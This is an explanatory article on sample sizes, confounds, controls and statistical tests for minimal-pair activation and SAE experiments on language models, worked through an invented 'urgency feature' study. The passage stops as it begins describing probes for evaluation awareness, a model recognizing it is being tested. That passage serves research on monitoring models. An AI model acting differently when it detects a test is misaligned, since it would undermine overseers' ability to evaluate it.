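# Sample sizes, controls and null baselines for minimal-pair interpretability experiments

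## What a minimal-pair experiment on a language model measures

A minimal pair is a pair of texts that differ in one chosen respect and are otherwise as alike as possible. Linguists have long used such pairs to find out which differences matter in a language. For example, English speakers hear "bat" and "pat" as different words, so the contrast between b and p carries meaning in English. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have adopted the method. They feed both texts to a language model, record the intermediate numbers it computes for each, and compare them.

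Minimal-pair experiments vary widely in size. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 150,000 pairs across more than 100 models in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*. In a small experiment, a researcher writes a dozen pairs, compares thousands of internal quantities, and concludes, for example, that "this feature represents urgency". How well the experiment supports that conclusion depends on the number of pairs, the controls, and what the same analysis returns when there is no effect to find.

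### From text to activation difference

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token position, called the activation at that layer and position. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward an organization's values, describes these activations as a running record that each layer reads from and writes to, and that the model uses to choose its next token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers each (Gupta and Shenk, 2026, *Time in the Residual Stream*), so a ten-token sentence produces about 600,000 numbers.

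Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, runs Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on a single pair of texts, "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Tuomi takes the activation at the last token of each text and subtracts one from the other. The last token is "was" in both texts, so any difference comes from the earlier words. Tuomi then multiplies the difference by the matrix that the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying either activation alone by this matrix gives filler such as "not" and "more". The difference gives "delicious" and "flavor" at one end of the range of scores and "grooming" and "Paw" at the other.

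The subtraction keeps every difference between the two texts, including unintended ones. Tuomi found that changing only "The" to "the" at the start of the sentence produced a difference of length 40 at layer 20, compared with 68 for the contrast between the food and the animal at the same layer. An unintended change in capitalization can therefore account for a large part of what looks like a difference in meaning.

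Averaging over many pairs removes some of this. An incidental difference that points one way in one pair and another way in the next tends to cancel, while a difference common to all the pairs stays. With *n* pairs, and with *a*ᵢ⁺ and *a*ᵢ⁻ for the activations on the two sides of pair *i*, the average is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻).

This is the difference-in-means direction, *d*. Researchers have to decide where in the text to read the activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common recipe, which uses the activation at the last token in one layer. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens of an answer. The direction can also serve as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Researchers measure how far a new activation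 lies along *d* and classify the text by the result.

Another way to read activations is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features, or learned units, out of thousands. Its encoder computes *f*(*x*) = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where *x* is the activation, *W*ₑ and *b*ₑ are learned weights and offsets, and σ sets small values to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from the remaining features. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and a small number of active features, without reference to human concepts. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prefer the word "latent" to "feature", so that nobody mistakes the unit for a concept that the model itself holds. They released SAEs with 2¹⁴, or 16,384, features for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists widths of about 16,000 and 262,000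 for the SAEs that accompany the newer Gemma 3 models, so 16,384 is now at the small end of the range.

### The urgency study

An invented study will make the difficulties concrete. A researcher wants to know whether a model represents urgency. There is a reasonable motive for looking, since *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it tested wrote shorter answers when the prompt expressed urgency. The researcher writes 12 pairs along the lines of "Please review the contract right now" and "Please review the contract at some point", picks one layer, and loads an SAE with 16,384 features. The analysis has five steps:

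1. Run all 24 sentences and encode the activation at every token into feature values.
2. Pool over tokens: for each sentence, average each feature over all tokens except the marker that opens the text.
3. Within each pair, subtract the calm sentence's averages from the urgent sentence's averages.
4. For each feature, average the 12 differences.
5. Rank the features by the size of that mean difference and name the winner "the urgency feature".

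Most of this is ordinary practice. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) also averages SAE features over tokens, subtracts within a pair of contrasting stories and takes the feature with the largest difference. However, it uses 5,000 pairs, and it uses the result to score whole SAEs. Naming the selected feature after a concept is a further step, and the one that needs justification.

Suppose feature 9,041 ranks first, with these differences in the 12 pairs: 1.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.0, 1.1, 0.5, −0.1, 0.8, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.60.

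### Four claims that rest on the same number

A researcher could cite that 0.60 in support of at least four different statements.

| Claim | In the urgency study | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These pairs differ here | Feature 9,041 is higher, on average, on the urgent side of these 12 pairs, at this layer of this model | The measurement itself |
| Texts of this kind differ in general | Feature 9,041 tends to be higher in urgent requests than in calm ones | A sample of pairs and a statistical test |
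| The difference follows the concept | Feature 9,041 responds to urgency and not to something that accompanies it | Pairs that separate urgency from its companions |
| The model uses the difference | Feature 9,041 affects what the model writes | An intervention |

Published papers often shift from one kind of claim to another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that 53.5% used wording stronger than the method supports. The share fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may just be convention, such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the annotation and people checked part of it, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Joshi and colleagues attribute the overstatement to unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are wrong.

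The claim about these particular pairs needs no statistics, because the same text gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding. One pair is enough to show that feature 9,041 can be higher for an urgent sentence than for its calm partner. Tuomi states that the published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings. Such a selection is fair evidence that legible contrasts occur, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do. Exploratory work doesn't need statistics either, so a researcher can reasonably publish the top 20 features as candidates for a later test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls for much stricter testing in the field, exempts studies whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

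A general claim covers sentences the researcher did not write. The 12 pairs are a sample of all pairs of that kind, and a different 12 would have given a different mean.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect is absent. In the urgency study, the null hypothesis is that urgent wording makes no difference to feature 9,041, so the difference in any pair is as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test are true. Twelve pairs allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of signs, and 12 of these put the mean at least 0.60 from zero in either direction. The p-value is therefore 12/4,096, or about 0.003. Researchers usually compare it with a cut-off fixed in advance, most often 0.05.

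One of "all the other assumptions" is that nobody selected the result for presentation because of how it came out, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses. Our researcher broke this assumption by taking the largest of 16,384 mean differences. A search that large makes false positives likely, meaning reported effects where none exist. Even if no feature responded to urgency, we would expect up to 48 of the 16,384 to reach a p-value of 0.003 by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons deals with this, and so does testing feature 9,041 alone on held-out pairs, which are pairs that played no part in choosing it.

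*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a neuroscience experiment in which standard analyses found "social" brain activity in a dead fish. The paper's authors ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. Uncorrected tests still found components of the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. The authors deliberately left out the correction and do not expect those correlations to survive one.

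Effect size, unlike the p-value, describes how large a difference is. The raw mean difference of 0.60 is hard to judge because each feature has its own scale. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the differences, here 0.51, gives a paired effect size of 1.17. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* explains that this quantity does not grow merely because the study adds pairs, whereas the usual test statistic does. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the researcher had chosen feature 9,041 beforehand, the 95% interval for its mean difference would run from about 0.27 to 0.93. Because the researcher instead picked it for having the strongest result among many features, its true difference is probably smaller than 0.60.

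Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. Suppose another feature responds to urgency with a paired effect size of 0.5. A standard paired test on 12 pairs, at the 0.05 cut-off, would detect the effect only about 35% of the time. A feature that fails the test in a study this small may therefore still respond to urgency.

None of these quantities measures whether the difference comes from the concept or from a confound, which is something else that also differs between the two sides of the pairs. If every urgent sentence contains the word "now", then feature 9,041 may be a detector for "now". Averaging over pairs does not remove this confound, because it differs in the same way in every pair. Adding more pairs of the same kind lowers the p-value, which makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

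Two studies of a related concept, the time horizon of a plan, show how hard the separation is. Gupta and Shenk studied how models represent horizons from this afternoon to the end of the century. When they had a model generate sentences with explicit time phrases, they banned words such as "urgent", "crisis" and "immediately" because urgency would have confounded the contrast, just as a near deadline is a confound in the urgency study. Mráz and Shenk concede that their short-term and long-term answers may also differ in urgency, so they take their probe's accuracy only as evidence that the contrast is available in the model's activations. Their difference-in-means direction classified up to 96% of held-out answers correctly when the texts contained explicit time markers, and up to 77% when the time horizon had to be inferred from the meaning. The gap suggests that part of the original success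 came from the wording, although the second set of texts differed in other ways too. The urgency study lacks pairs that would distinguish the candidates, such as urgent requests without "now" and calm sentences with it.

A feature that reliably tracks urgency may still not affect what the model writes, because a network can carry information that its later layers don't use. Gupta and Shenk ranked attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, in two ways. One ranking was based on how well a probe could read the time horizon from a head's output, and the other on how much the model's output changed when they altered the head. In all seven models, the two top-ten lists had almost no heads in common.

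To show that the model uses a difference, the researcher therefore has to intervene by changing the activation during a run and watching the output. Joshi and colleagues explain what such an intervention does and does not show, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. Similarly, if feature 9,041 were really a detector for "now" rather than urgency, raising it might well make the model's answers shorter. The researcher would then have found a way to shorten answers, but not the urgency feature.

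## Building the pairs

Because urgency and the word "now" are confounded in the urgency study, the researcher has to separate them when writing the sentences. Linguists have long designed contrasts with this problem in mind, and many of their methods also work for activations.

### From word pairs to test suites

"Bat" and "pat" differ only in their first sound, so someone who hears two different words must be reacting to that difference. Syntacticians, who study sentence structure, use the same logic when they ask a native speaker whether "The cats annoy Tim" or "The cats annoys Tim" sounds better. The sentences share their topic, length and nearly all their words, so a preference for the first is evidence of a rule of subject-verb agreement.

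*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of such pairs in 101 languages, traces the method's use on language models to a 2016 study by Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg. They took sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the correct form than to the incorrect one.

Natural sentences differ in many ways that a researcher can't control, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs from templates. For sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles", they included all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. A model that always prefers "smiles", perhaps because it is the more common form, fails whenever the subject is plural. Marvin and Linzen also tested an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words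 before it. It scored 79% on the simplest agreement pairs, so a moderately good score on those pairs is weak evidence that a model knows sentence structure.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 67 kinds of contrast in English, with 1,000 generated pairs for each. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. To check the pairs, 20 people judged five examples of each kind. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of cases, and individuals did so in 88.6%. Warstadt and colleagues left out two further kinds of contrast that failed this check.

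*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's template-generated sentences for having little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had argued that an odd meaning does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. That defence is reasonable when testing which sentence a model assigns the higher probability, but it doesn't address the lack of variety. If 1,000 pairs come from one template, their average activation difference may hold only for that template.

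Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, used far fewer items, typically 20 to 30 per test, but wrote most of them in four versions. Their tests became part of SyntaxGym, an online platform for evaluating language models. One item has these versions:

- (A) "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home"
- (B) the same sentence with "forgotten" instead of "kicked"
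- (C) version A with "who was" added before "kicked"
- (D) version B with "who was" added before "forgotten"

In A, readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". "Forgotten" can't be a main verb here, so B should cause less difficulty. Hu and colleagues measured the difficulty as surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to "found". But A and B also differ in how common "kicked" and "forgotten" are and in what usually follows them. C and D contain the same two words, and "who was" prevents the misreading. The measure of interest is therefore the interaction, (A − B) − (C − D). Anything the two words add to surprisal on their own appears in both differences and cancels.

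### When a few judgments were enough

For decades, syntacticians mostly relied on their own judgments of sentences. Critics, notably Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko, argued that these judgments can be biased toward the researcher's theory and don't show how large an effect is. In response, Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida tested 148 contrasts in 2013, drawn at random from a leading journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*. When participants had to choose between the two sentences in each contrast, they confirmed 140 of the contrasts, or 95%. Sprouse and his co-authors considered a 5% error rate a reasonable starting point, since psychologists accept a similar rate of false positives.

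Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, repeated the exercise with 100 other contrasts from the same journal. They found significant effects in the predicted direction for 92 contrasts in a rating experiment, 92 in a forced-choice experiment, and 89 in both. These results are similar to the earlier ones, but Mahowald and colleagues were more concerned about errors, because the average paper in the sample had 33 examples and a 5% error rate would leave it with one or two doubtful judgments.

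Mahowald and colleagues still thought large experiments were often unnecessary. They propose showing five people five different sentence pairs, one pair each. If all five prefer the predicted sentence, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 75% of people would agree. Five answers are enough only because they used the results from the 100 earlier contrasts as a prior, a starting estimate that new data update. The prior counts for about as much as seven earlier answers, six of them in favour of the prediction. Without it, the researcher would need 12 unanimous answers.

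They tried the rule on their own data by repeatedly drawing five answers per contrast. On average, 54 of the 100 contrasts passed, and only 0.2% of those that passed went in the opposite direction in the full experiment. The rule has several conditions, and the urgency study meets few of them.

| Condition for relying on five judgments | The urgency study |
|---|---|
| The researcher expects a clear effect in one particular contrast | The researcher picked feature 9,041 after seeing the results |
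| Earlier results show how large such effects usually are | The researcher has no such record for the features of this SAE |
| Each judgment comes from a different person and a different pair | There are 12 different pairs but only one model |
| The judgments are unanimous | The feature rose in ten pairs, fell in one and stayed the same in one |
| Nobody repeats the test until it succeeds | The search in effect ran the test 16,384 times |

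The biggest problem is that the test is repeated for 16,384 features. By chance alone, up to one in 32 of them, or 512, would rise in all five pairs. Mahowald and colleagues also warn that unanimous answers don't show why people prefer a sentence. People may reject a sentence because it describes something implausible, even if its grammar is fine.

A model's activations don't vary between runs, whereas people's responses can change when they get tired or misread the instructions. Researchers studying a model therefore gain more from adding sentences than from repeating runs. The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 against treating a handful of sentences as if they were the whole language.

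Schoenmakers (2025), in *How a Simple Increase in the Number of Items*, quotes advice to syntacticians ranging from two sentences per condition to eight or more. Schoenmakers analyzed 52 datasets on "islands", constructions that resist questions such as "What do you worry if the lawyer forgot at the office?". Most of the experiments had shown each participant only two sentences per condition, and the reliability of individual participants' scores was moderate. Schoenmakers recommends six per condition, which takes 24 items in a design with four versions of each item, because each participant reads only one version of each item. A model can process all four versions in separate runs, with nothing carried over between them, so the same 24 items would give 24 measurements per condition. The recommendation of six concerns the reliability of human participants, so it isn't a target for activation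 studies.

### Linguistic pairs applied to activations

A BLiMP pair contains one correct sentence and one incorrect sentence, so the difference in activations mixes the grammatical feature under study, such as singular or plural, with the model's response to the error. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses pairs of correct sentences and therefore starts from SyntaxGym, even though BLiMP has many more examples. One of its pairs is "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are", with the distracting noun "senators" unchanged.

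SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, so Arora and colleagues cut the sentences into regions and recombined them. This gave each of 29 tasks 400 pairs for finding a direction and 100 others for testing it. Many of these pairs share words and phrases, so the 500 pairs carry less information than 500 separately written ones.

To test a direction, they replaced one sentence's activation along that direction with the other sentence's. They then measured how far the model's prediction moved, for example from "is" to "are". On a scale where 0 means no effect, the difference-in-means direction scored 2.91 in the largest model and a random direction scored 0.01. Distributed alignment search, which trains its direction to change the model's output, scored 9.95.

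Arora and colleagues then repeated the test with arbitrary targets, requiring the model to produce "dog" for one side of the contrast and "give" for the other. After they subtracted the scores on this control task, difference-in-means scored 2.85 and distributed alignment search scored 2.48. Most of the apparent advantage of distributed alignment search had come from its ability to force almost any output.

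Zhou and colleagues paired grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, covering 150 kinds of contrast in English, Chinese and Russian. They computed the cosine similarity between the activation differences of two pairs, which is 1 if the differences point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The differences were much more similar when both pairs tested the same narrow grammatical point than when they tested different points. The gap roughly halved with each step to broader categories.

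Zhou and colleagues interpret this as evidence about how models represent grammar, assuming that subtraction cancels everything else. Their examples suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of it, because all the highly similar pairs they print repeat the same change of words. "Anne hasn't respected herself/itself" resembles "Dana hasn't respected herself/itself", and the Chinese examples all add the same question particle. A model that represented only the change from "herself" to "itself" would also produce similar differences for the Anne and Dana pairs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs in their datasets may differ in more than one respect.

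Their comparison across languages is weaker still. They report that each of three English categories most resembled its Chinese counterpart, but for words like "ever" and "any", the similarity to that counterpart was 0.01783, compared with 0.01780 for the next closest category, which was unrelated.

### Matching, crossing and checking

A difference in sentence length can create an effect by itself in the urgency study, because the analysis averages each feature over the tokens of a sentence. "Please review the contract right now" has six words and "Please review the contract at some point" has seven. Suppose each word is one token, and a feature has the value 8.4 at "contract" and zero everywhere else. The model reads from left to right, so the value at "contract" is the same in both sentences. But the averages are 8.4/6 = 1.4 and 8.4/7 = 1.2, a difference of 0.2 that is unrelated to urgency.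 If most of the calm sentences are longer, this happens in many pairs. Words don't always correspond to tokens, and BLiMP even counts "visit" and "drop by" as equally long, so the researcher should count tokens with the model's own tokenizer.

Studies that compare activations at a single position need the same token there in both sentences, because otherwise the difference partly reflects the token's identity. The contract sentences, for example, end in "now" and "point", so their final activations would differ whether or not the model represented urgency. Arora and colleagues handled unequal lengths by comparing activations at the last token of each matching region. The simplest solution is to place the changed words early and end both sentences with the same few words.

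Word frequency matters mainly when it differs between the two sides. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 BLiMP contrasts with common words and again with very rare ones. Sentences with rarer words became steadily less probable, yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A rare word that both sentences share therefore does little harm to the comparison. If only the urgent side has a rare word, such as "forthwith", a feature that responds to rare words could look like a feature for urgency. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) describes mixed findings on individual words. Marvin and Linzen attributed better performance on "be" than on "swim" to frequency, but a later study found no link between a noun's frequency and accuracy on agreement.

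Some cues are hard to remove because they are part of how people normally express the concept. The researcher can cross them with the concept instead, as Hu and colleagues did with their four versions. For urgency and "now", an item could look like this:

- (a) The contract is now on your desk; you have ten minutes to review it.
- (b) The contract is now on your desk; you have ten months to review it.
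- (c) The contract is back on your desk; you have ten minutes to review it.
- (d) The contract is back on your desk; you have ten months to review it.

If each letter stands for the feature's average value in that sentence, three quantities summarize the item:

- urgency effect = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2
- "now" effect = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2
- interaction = (a − b) − (c − d)

The numbers below describe three invented features.

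| The feature responds to | a | b | c | d | Urgency effect | "Now" effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The word "now" | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "Now" in urgent sentences only | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

Comparing only (a) with (d) would give a difference of 1.1 for all three. The original urgency study in effect makes this comparison, since "now" appears only on the urgent side.

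Syntacticians usually care most about the interaction, because their theories predict one. Here the urgency effect is the main result, and the interaction shows whether that effect depends on "now". A large interaction is harder to interpret in an SAE, which sets small values to zero. Urgency and "now" might each push a feature part of the way to its threshold, so that it activates only when both are present.

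Crossing deals with one known cue. To guard against others, the researcher should express each side of the contrast in several ways. If "ten minutes" marks urgency in all 12 items, "minutes" replaces "now" as the confound. Some grammatical contrasts give similar results when the wording changes. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for the 1% of activation components in seven models that best separated correct from incorrect sentences. Two BLiMP sets test whether words like "this" and "these" agree with their nouns. One creates the error by changing the noun and the other by changing "this" or "these". On average, 86% of the components found with one set were also found with the other. However, each set had 1,000 pairs, so the result doesn't show that a dozen would be enough.

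The order of the two sentences in a pair matters only when both appear in the same prompt, for instance in a question about which request is more urgent. The urgent sentence should then come first in half the prompts. The position of the urgent words within a sentence should also be balanced, because a feature may respond to whether words come early or late.

The last step is to find out whether other people see the intended contrast. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) generated pairs in 33 languages around words like "anymore", which usually need a negation. Reviewers checked pairs in 17 of the languages and, in 61 of 638 judgments (9.6%), found that the pair lacked the intended contrast. For English the figure was 30%. Güven and colleagues deliberately included pairs on which models did extremely well or badly, so the error rate in the whole collection may be different. Even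 so, careful authors write a fair number of pairs that don't work.

For the urgency study, the reviewers shouldn't know the hypothesis. The researcher could show them the two sentences in random order and first ask how they differ. An answer such as "one is ruder" would reveal a confound that a question about urgency would not. The researcher should ask which sentence is more urgent only after that. The prior of Mahowald and colleagues comes from judgments of grammar, so it is safer to use the figure without a prior. If 12 reviewers judge one pair each and all choose the intended side, reviewers would probably choose it in at least about 75% of such judgments.

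### Three urgency pairs, rebuilt

| First version | Problem | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Please review the contract right now. / Please review the contract at some point. | "Now" on the urgent side; different lengths and endings | The contract is back on your desk; you have ten minutes to review it. / The contract is back on your desk; you have ten months to review it. |
| Send the invoice ASAP!! / Could you send the invoice when you have a chance? | A blunt command against a polite question; capitals and exclamation marks | Could you send the invoice? We are nearly out of time. / Could you send the invoice? We are still ahead of time. |
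| The kitchen is on fire, so leave your seat. / The kitchen is open late, so keep your seat. | Danger on the urgent side | The band is about to start, so find your seat. / The band is yet to arrive, so find your seat. |

The two sides of the contract pair now have the same word count and ending, and the two versions with "now" complete the crossed item. The invoice pair keeps the polite question on both sides and drops the unusual punctuation. Format can also mislead researchers in larger studies, for example if they test whether models recognize tests but only the test prompts look like benchmark questions.

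The kitchen pair shows that matching the form of the sentences isn't enough. Both sentences have nine words and end in "your seat", but a feature that responds to fire or danger would separate them easily. In the rebuilt pair, nothing bad happens in either sentence.

Each new pair still has a weakness. In the contract pair, "minutes" and "months" name different lengths of time. In the invoice pair, running out of time is bad news, and in the other pair, "start" and "arrive" are different events. The pairs are useful together because their weaknesses differ. If feature 9,041 rises only in the contract pair, it may respond to short units of time, and if it rises only in the invoice pair, it may respond to bad news. Neither explanation accounts for a feature that rises in all three pairs.

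## Deciding what counts as one independent observation

Turning the 12 urgency pairs into templates is faster than rebuilding them all by hand. The researcher can replace "contract" in "The contract is back on your desk; you have ten minutes to review it" with "invoice", "essay", "lease" and so on. Ten templates with 20 nouns each give 200 pairs, but these may carry no more information about urgency than 19 unrelated pairs would.

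Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, call two observations independent if knowing how far one lies from the population mean doesn't help you predict how far the other does. Pairs from one template usually aren't independent. If feature 9,041 rises by 1.2 when the deadline for a contract shrinks from months to minutes, it will probably rise by a similar amount when the deadline for a lease does. Winter and Grice give the example of 28 data points from four people, where the sample size is four for a conclusion about people in general.

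### Two hundred pairs from ten templates

The activation difference for pair *i* from template *j* has three parts:

*d*ᵢⱼ = *β* + *T*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *β* is the mean difference over all the templates the researcher might have written, *T*ⱼ is the amount by which template *j* departs from that mean, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the single pair. Let τ² be the variance of *T* and σ² the variance of *e*. With *k* templates of *m* pairs each, the variance of the overall mean is

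τ²/*k* + σ²/(*km*).

Adding pairs to each template shrinks only σ²/(*km*). The researcher can reduce τ²/*k* only by writing more templates.

The correlation between two pairs from the same template is *r* = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The variance of the mean is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be with *km* independent pairs, a factor called the design effect. With 20 pairs per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 pairs estimate the mean as precisely as 200/10.5, or about 19, independent pairs would. Ten templates with this correlation can't give more precision than 10/0.5 = 20 independent pairs, however many nouns the researcher adds.

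The same 200 pairs give much more statistical power when they come from more templates. The power figures below assume a correlation of 0.5, a paired effect size of 0.5 and a paired test on the template averages at the 0.05 cut-off.

| Templates | Pairs per template | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 19 | 49% |
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 36 | 82% |
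| 40 | 5 | 3 | 67 | 98% |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | over 99% |

With ten templates, even an unlimited supply of nouns would raise the power only to about 51%.

Ignoring the templates also produces false positives. Suppose a feature's ten template averages have a variance of 0.14 and the pairs within a template have a variance of 0.13. Then τ² is 0.14 − 0.13/20, or about 0.13, which makes the correlation about 0.5. Treating the 200 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.036 for the mean, but the correct figure is √(0.14/10), or 0.118. If the feature's true mean difference were zero, an ordinary test using the smaller standard error would still be significant more than half the time. The feature might rise in some templates and fall in others, and these changes would rarely cancel exactly across the ten templates the researcher happened to write.

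The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each template and analyze the ten averages. This works for all 16,384 features at once, even though each feature has its own correlation. The sign-flip test, explained in the next section, should likewise flip the signs of all the differences in a template together, not pair by pair.

### Words and sentences as a sample

Clark warned of the same problem in psychology in 1973. Researchers treated their participants as a sample of people, but they analyzed the test words as if no other words existed. Suppose people recognize ten nouns faster than ten verbs. Testing a thousand more people on the same 20 words would make the difference between those words very certain, but the ten nouns might just be unusually easy. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy because it treats the words as "fixed", or the same from one experiment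 to the next, when another researcher would have picked other words. In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests ignoring the variation between words, or between people, could in extreme cases produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

The fallacy has large effects in brain imaging, which resembles activation research in that it compares internal responses to two sets of stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalyzed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three simple shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded much more strongly to faces than to shapes, and the estimated difference was 26 times as large as its uncertainty. When the analysis treated the faces,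 like the people, as a sample, that ratio fell to 2.8. For angry against fearful faces, it fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference. The standard analysis had found a difference between angry and fearful faces in 27 of 100 brain regions, and the corrected one found it in none.

The correction made little difference when the scans covered many stimuli. It reduced the average result by 4% in a mental arithmetic task with more than 7,000 problems, compared with 45% in a language task that presented the same six stimuli to nearly everyone. Westfall and colleagues also point out that having too few stimuli caps power. If every participant sees the same few faces, a real effect may remain undetectable however many participants are added. The same limit applies to nouns in a template, which is why power with ten templates stops near 51%.

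Researchers who analyze individual observations without averaging them first usually fit a mixed model, which estimates the effect of interest together with the variation between groups such as people, words or templates. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, give the example of a pet-food company that serves two recipes to seven cats over 28 days and weighs what they eat at each of the 56 meals. Some cats eat more of everything, so the model includes a random intercept, which is a separate baseline for each cat. Some cats also like one recipe better than most cats do, so the model needs a random slope, which is a separate recipe effect for each cat.

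In the urgency study, feature 9,041 may be high in every sentence about contracts, whether urgent or calm. Subtracting within pairs removes this shared effect. But the gap between urgent and calm may also be larger for contracts than for concerts, and subtraction doesn't remove that variation. *T*ⱼ in the formula above represents it, and a model of the raw feature values needs a random slope for each template to account for it.

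Leaving out the random slopes can produce many false positives. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items under both of two conditions, with no true difference between the conditions. Models with only random intercepts gave false positives in 40–50% of the experiments, compared with about 6–7% for models that included random slopes. The exact rates depend on how much the simulated effect varied between people and items, but the intercept-only model did worse than an analysis that ignored the items. Barr and colleagues also looked at 20 articles in one psycholinguistics journal that had used mixed models. Six used only random intercepts, and another six didn't include this information.

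A mixed model corrects only for the groups the researcher puts into it, so it solves the problem of independence only if it includes every important source of variation, as Winter and Grice stress. When all templates have the same number of pairs, testing the template averages gives the same answer for the mean difference as a mixed model and is harder to get wrong.

### Tokens from the same response

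Neighbouring tokens in a text share most of their context, so their activations are very similar, and the 200 activations per layer from a 200-token text are not 200 independent observations. In one experiment, R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answered 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A simple classifier was then trained to identify which of the 50 responses a token came from, using the token's activation at layer 10. The responses contained more than 10,000 tokens in all. On tokens it had not trained on, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

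All the tokens of a response usually have the same label. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on tokens from 50 responses to test whether a model represents, partway through a response, that its final answer will be wrong. If the researcher assigns tokens to the training and test sets at random, nearly every response will have tokens in both. The classifier can then learn to recognize the individual responses and associate each one with its label. It would score well on the test tokens but fail on a new response.

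The remedy is to split by group, so that no response has tokens in both the training and test sets. For minimal pairs, the group should be the largest unit whose members resemble each other, so both sentences of a pair, and all pairs from one template, stay together. Splitting by group keeps these similarities from inflating the test score, but the classifier can still learn quirks of the training responses. Keeping only one activation per response is simpler and can be just as effective. The urgency study avoids the problem with tokens by averaging over each sentence before making comparisons.

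### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Researchers can more easily overlook the wording that all the pairs share than the templates and tokens, which are visible in the data. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied how much depends on this shared wording, using research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

The usual probe is the difference-in-means direction between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt lies further along this direction than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The researcher computes |AUROC − 0.5| at every layer and reports the largest value as the model's score.

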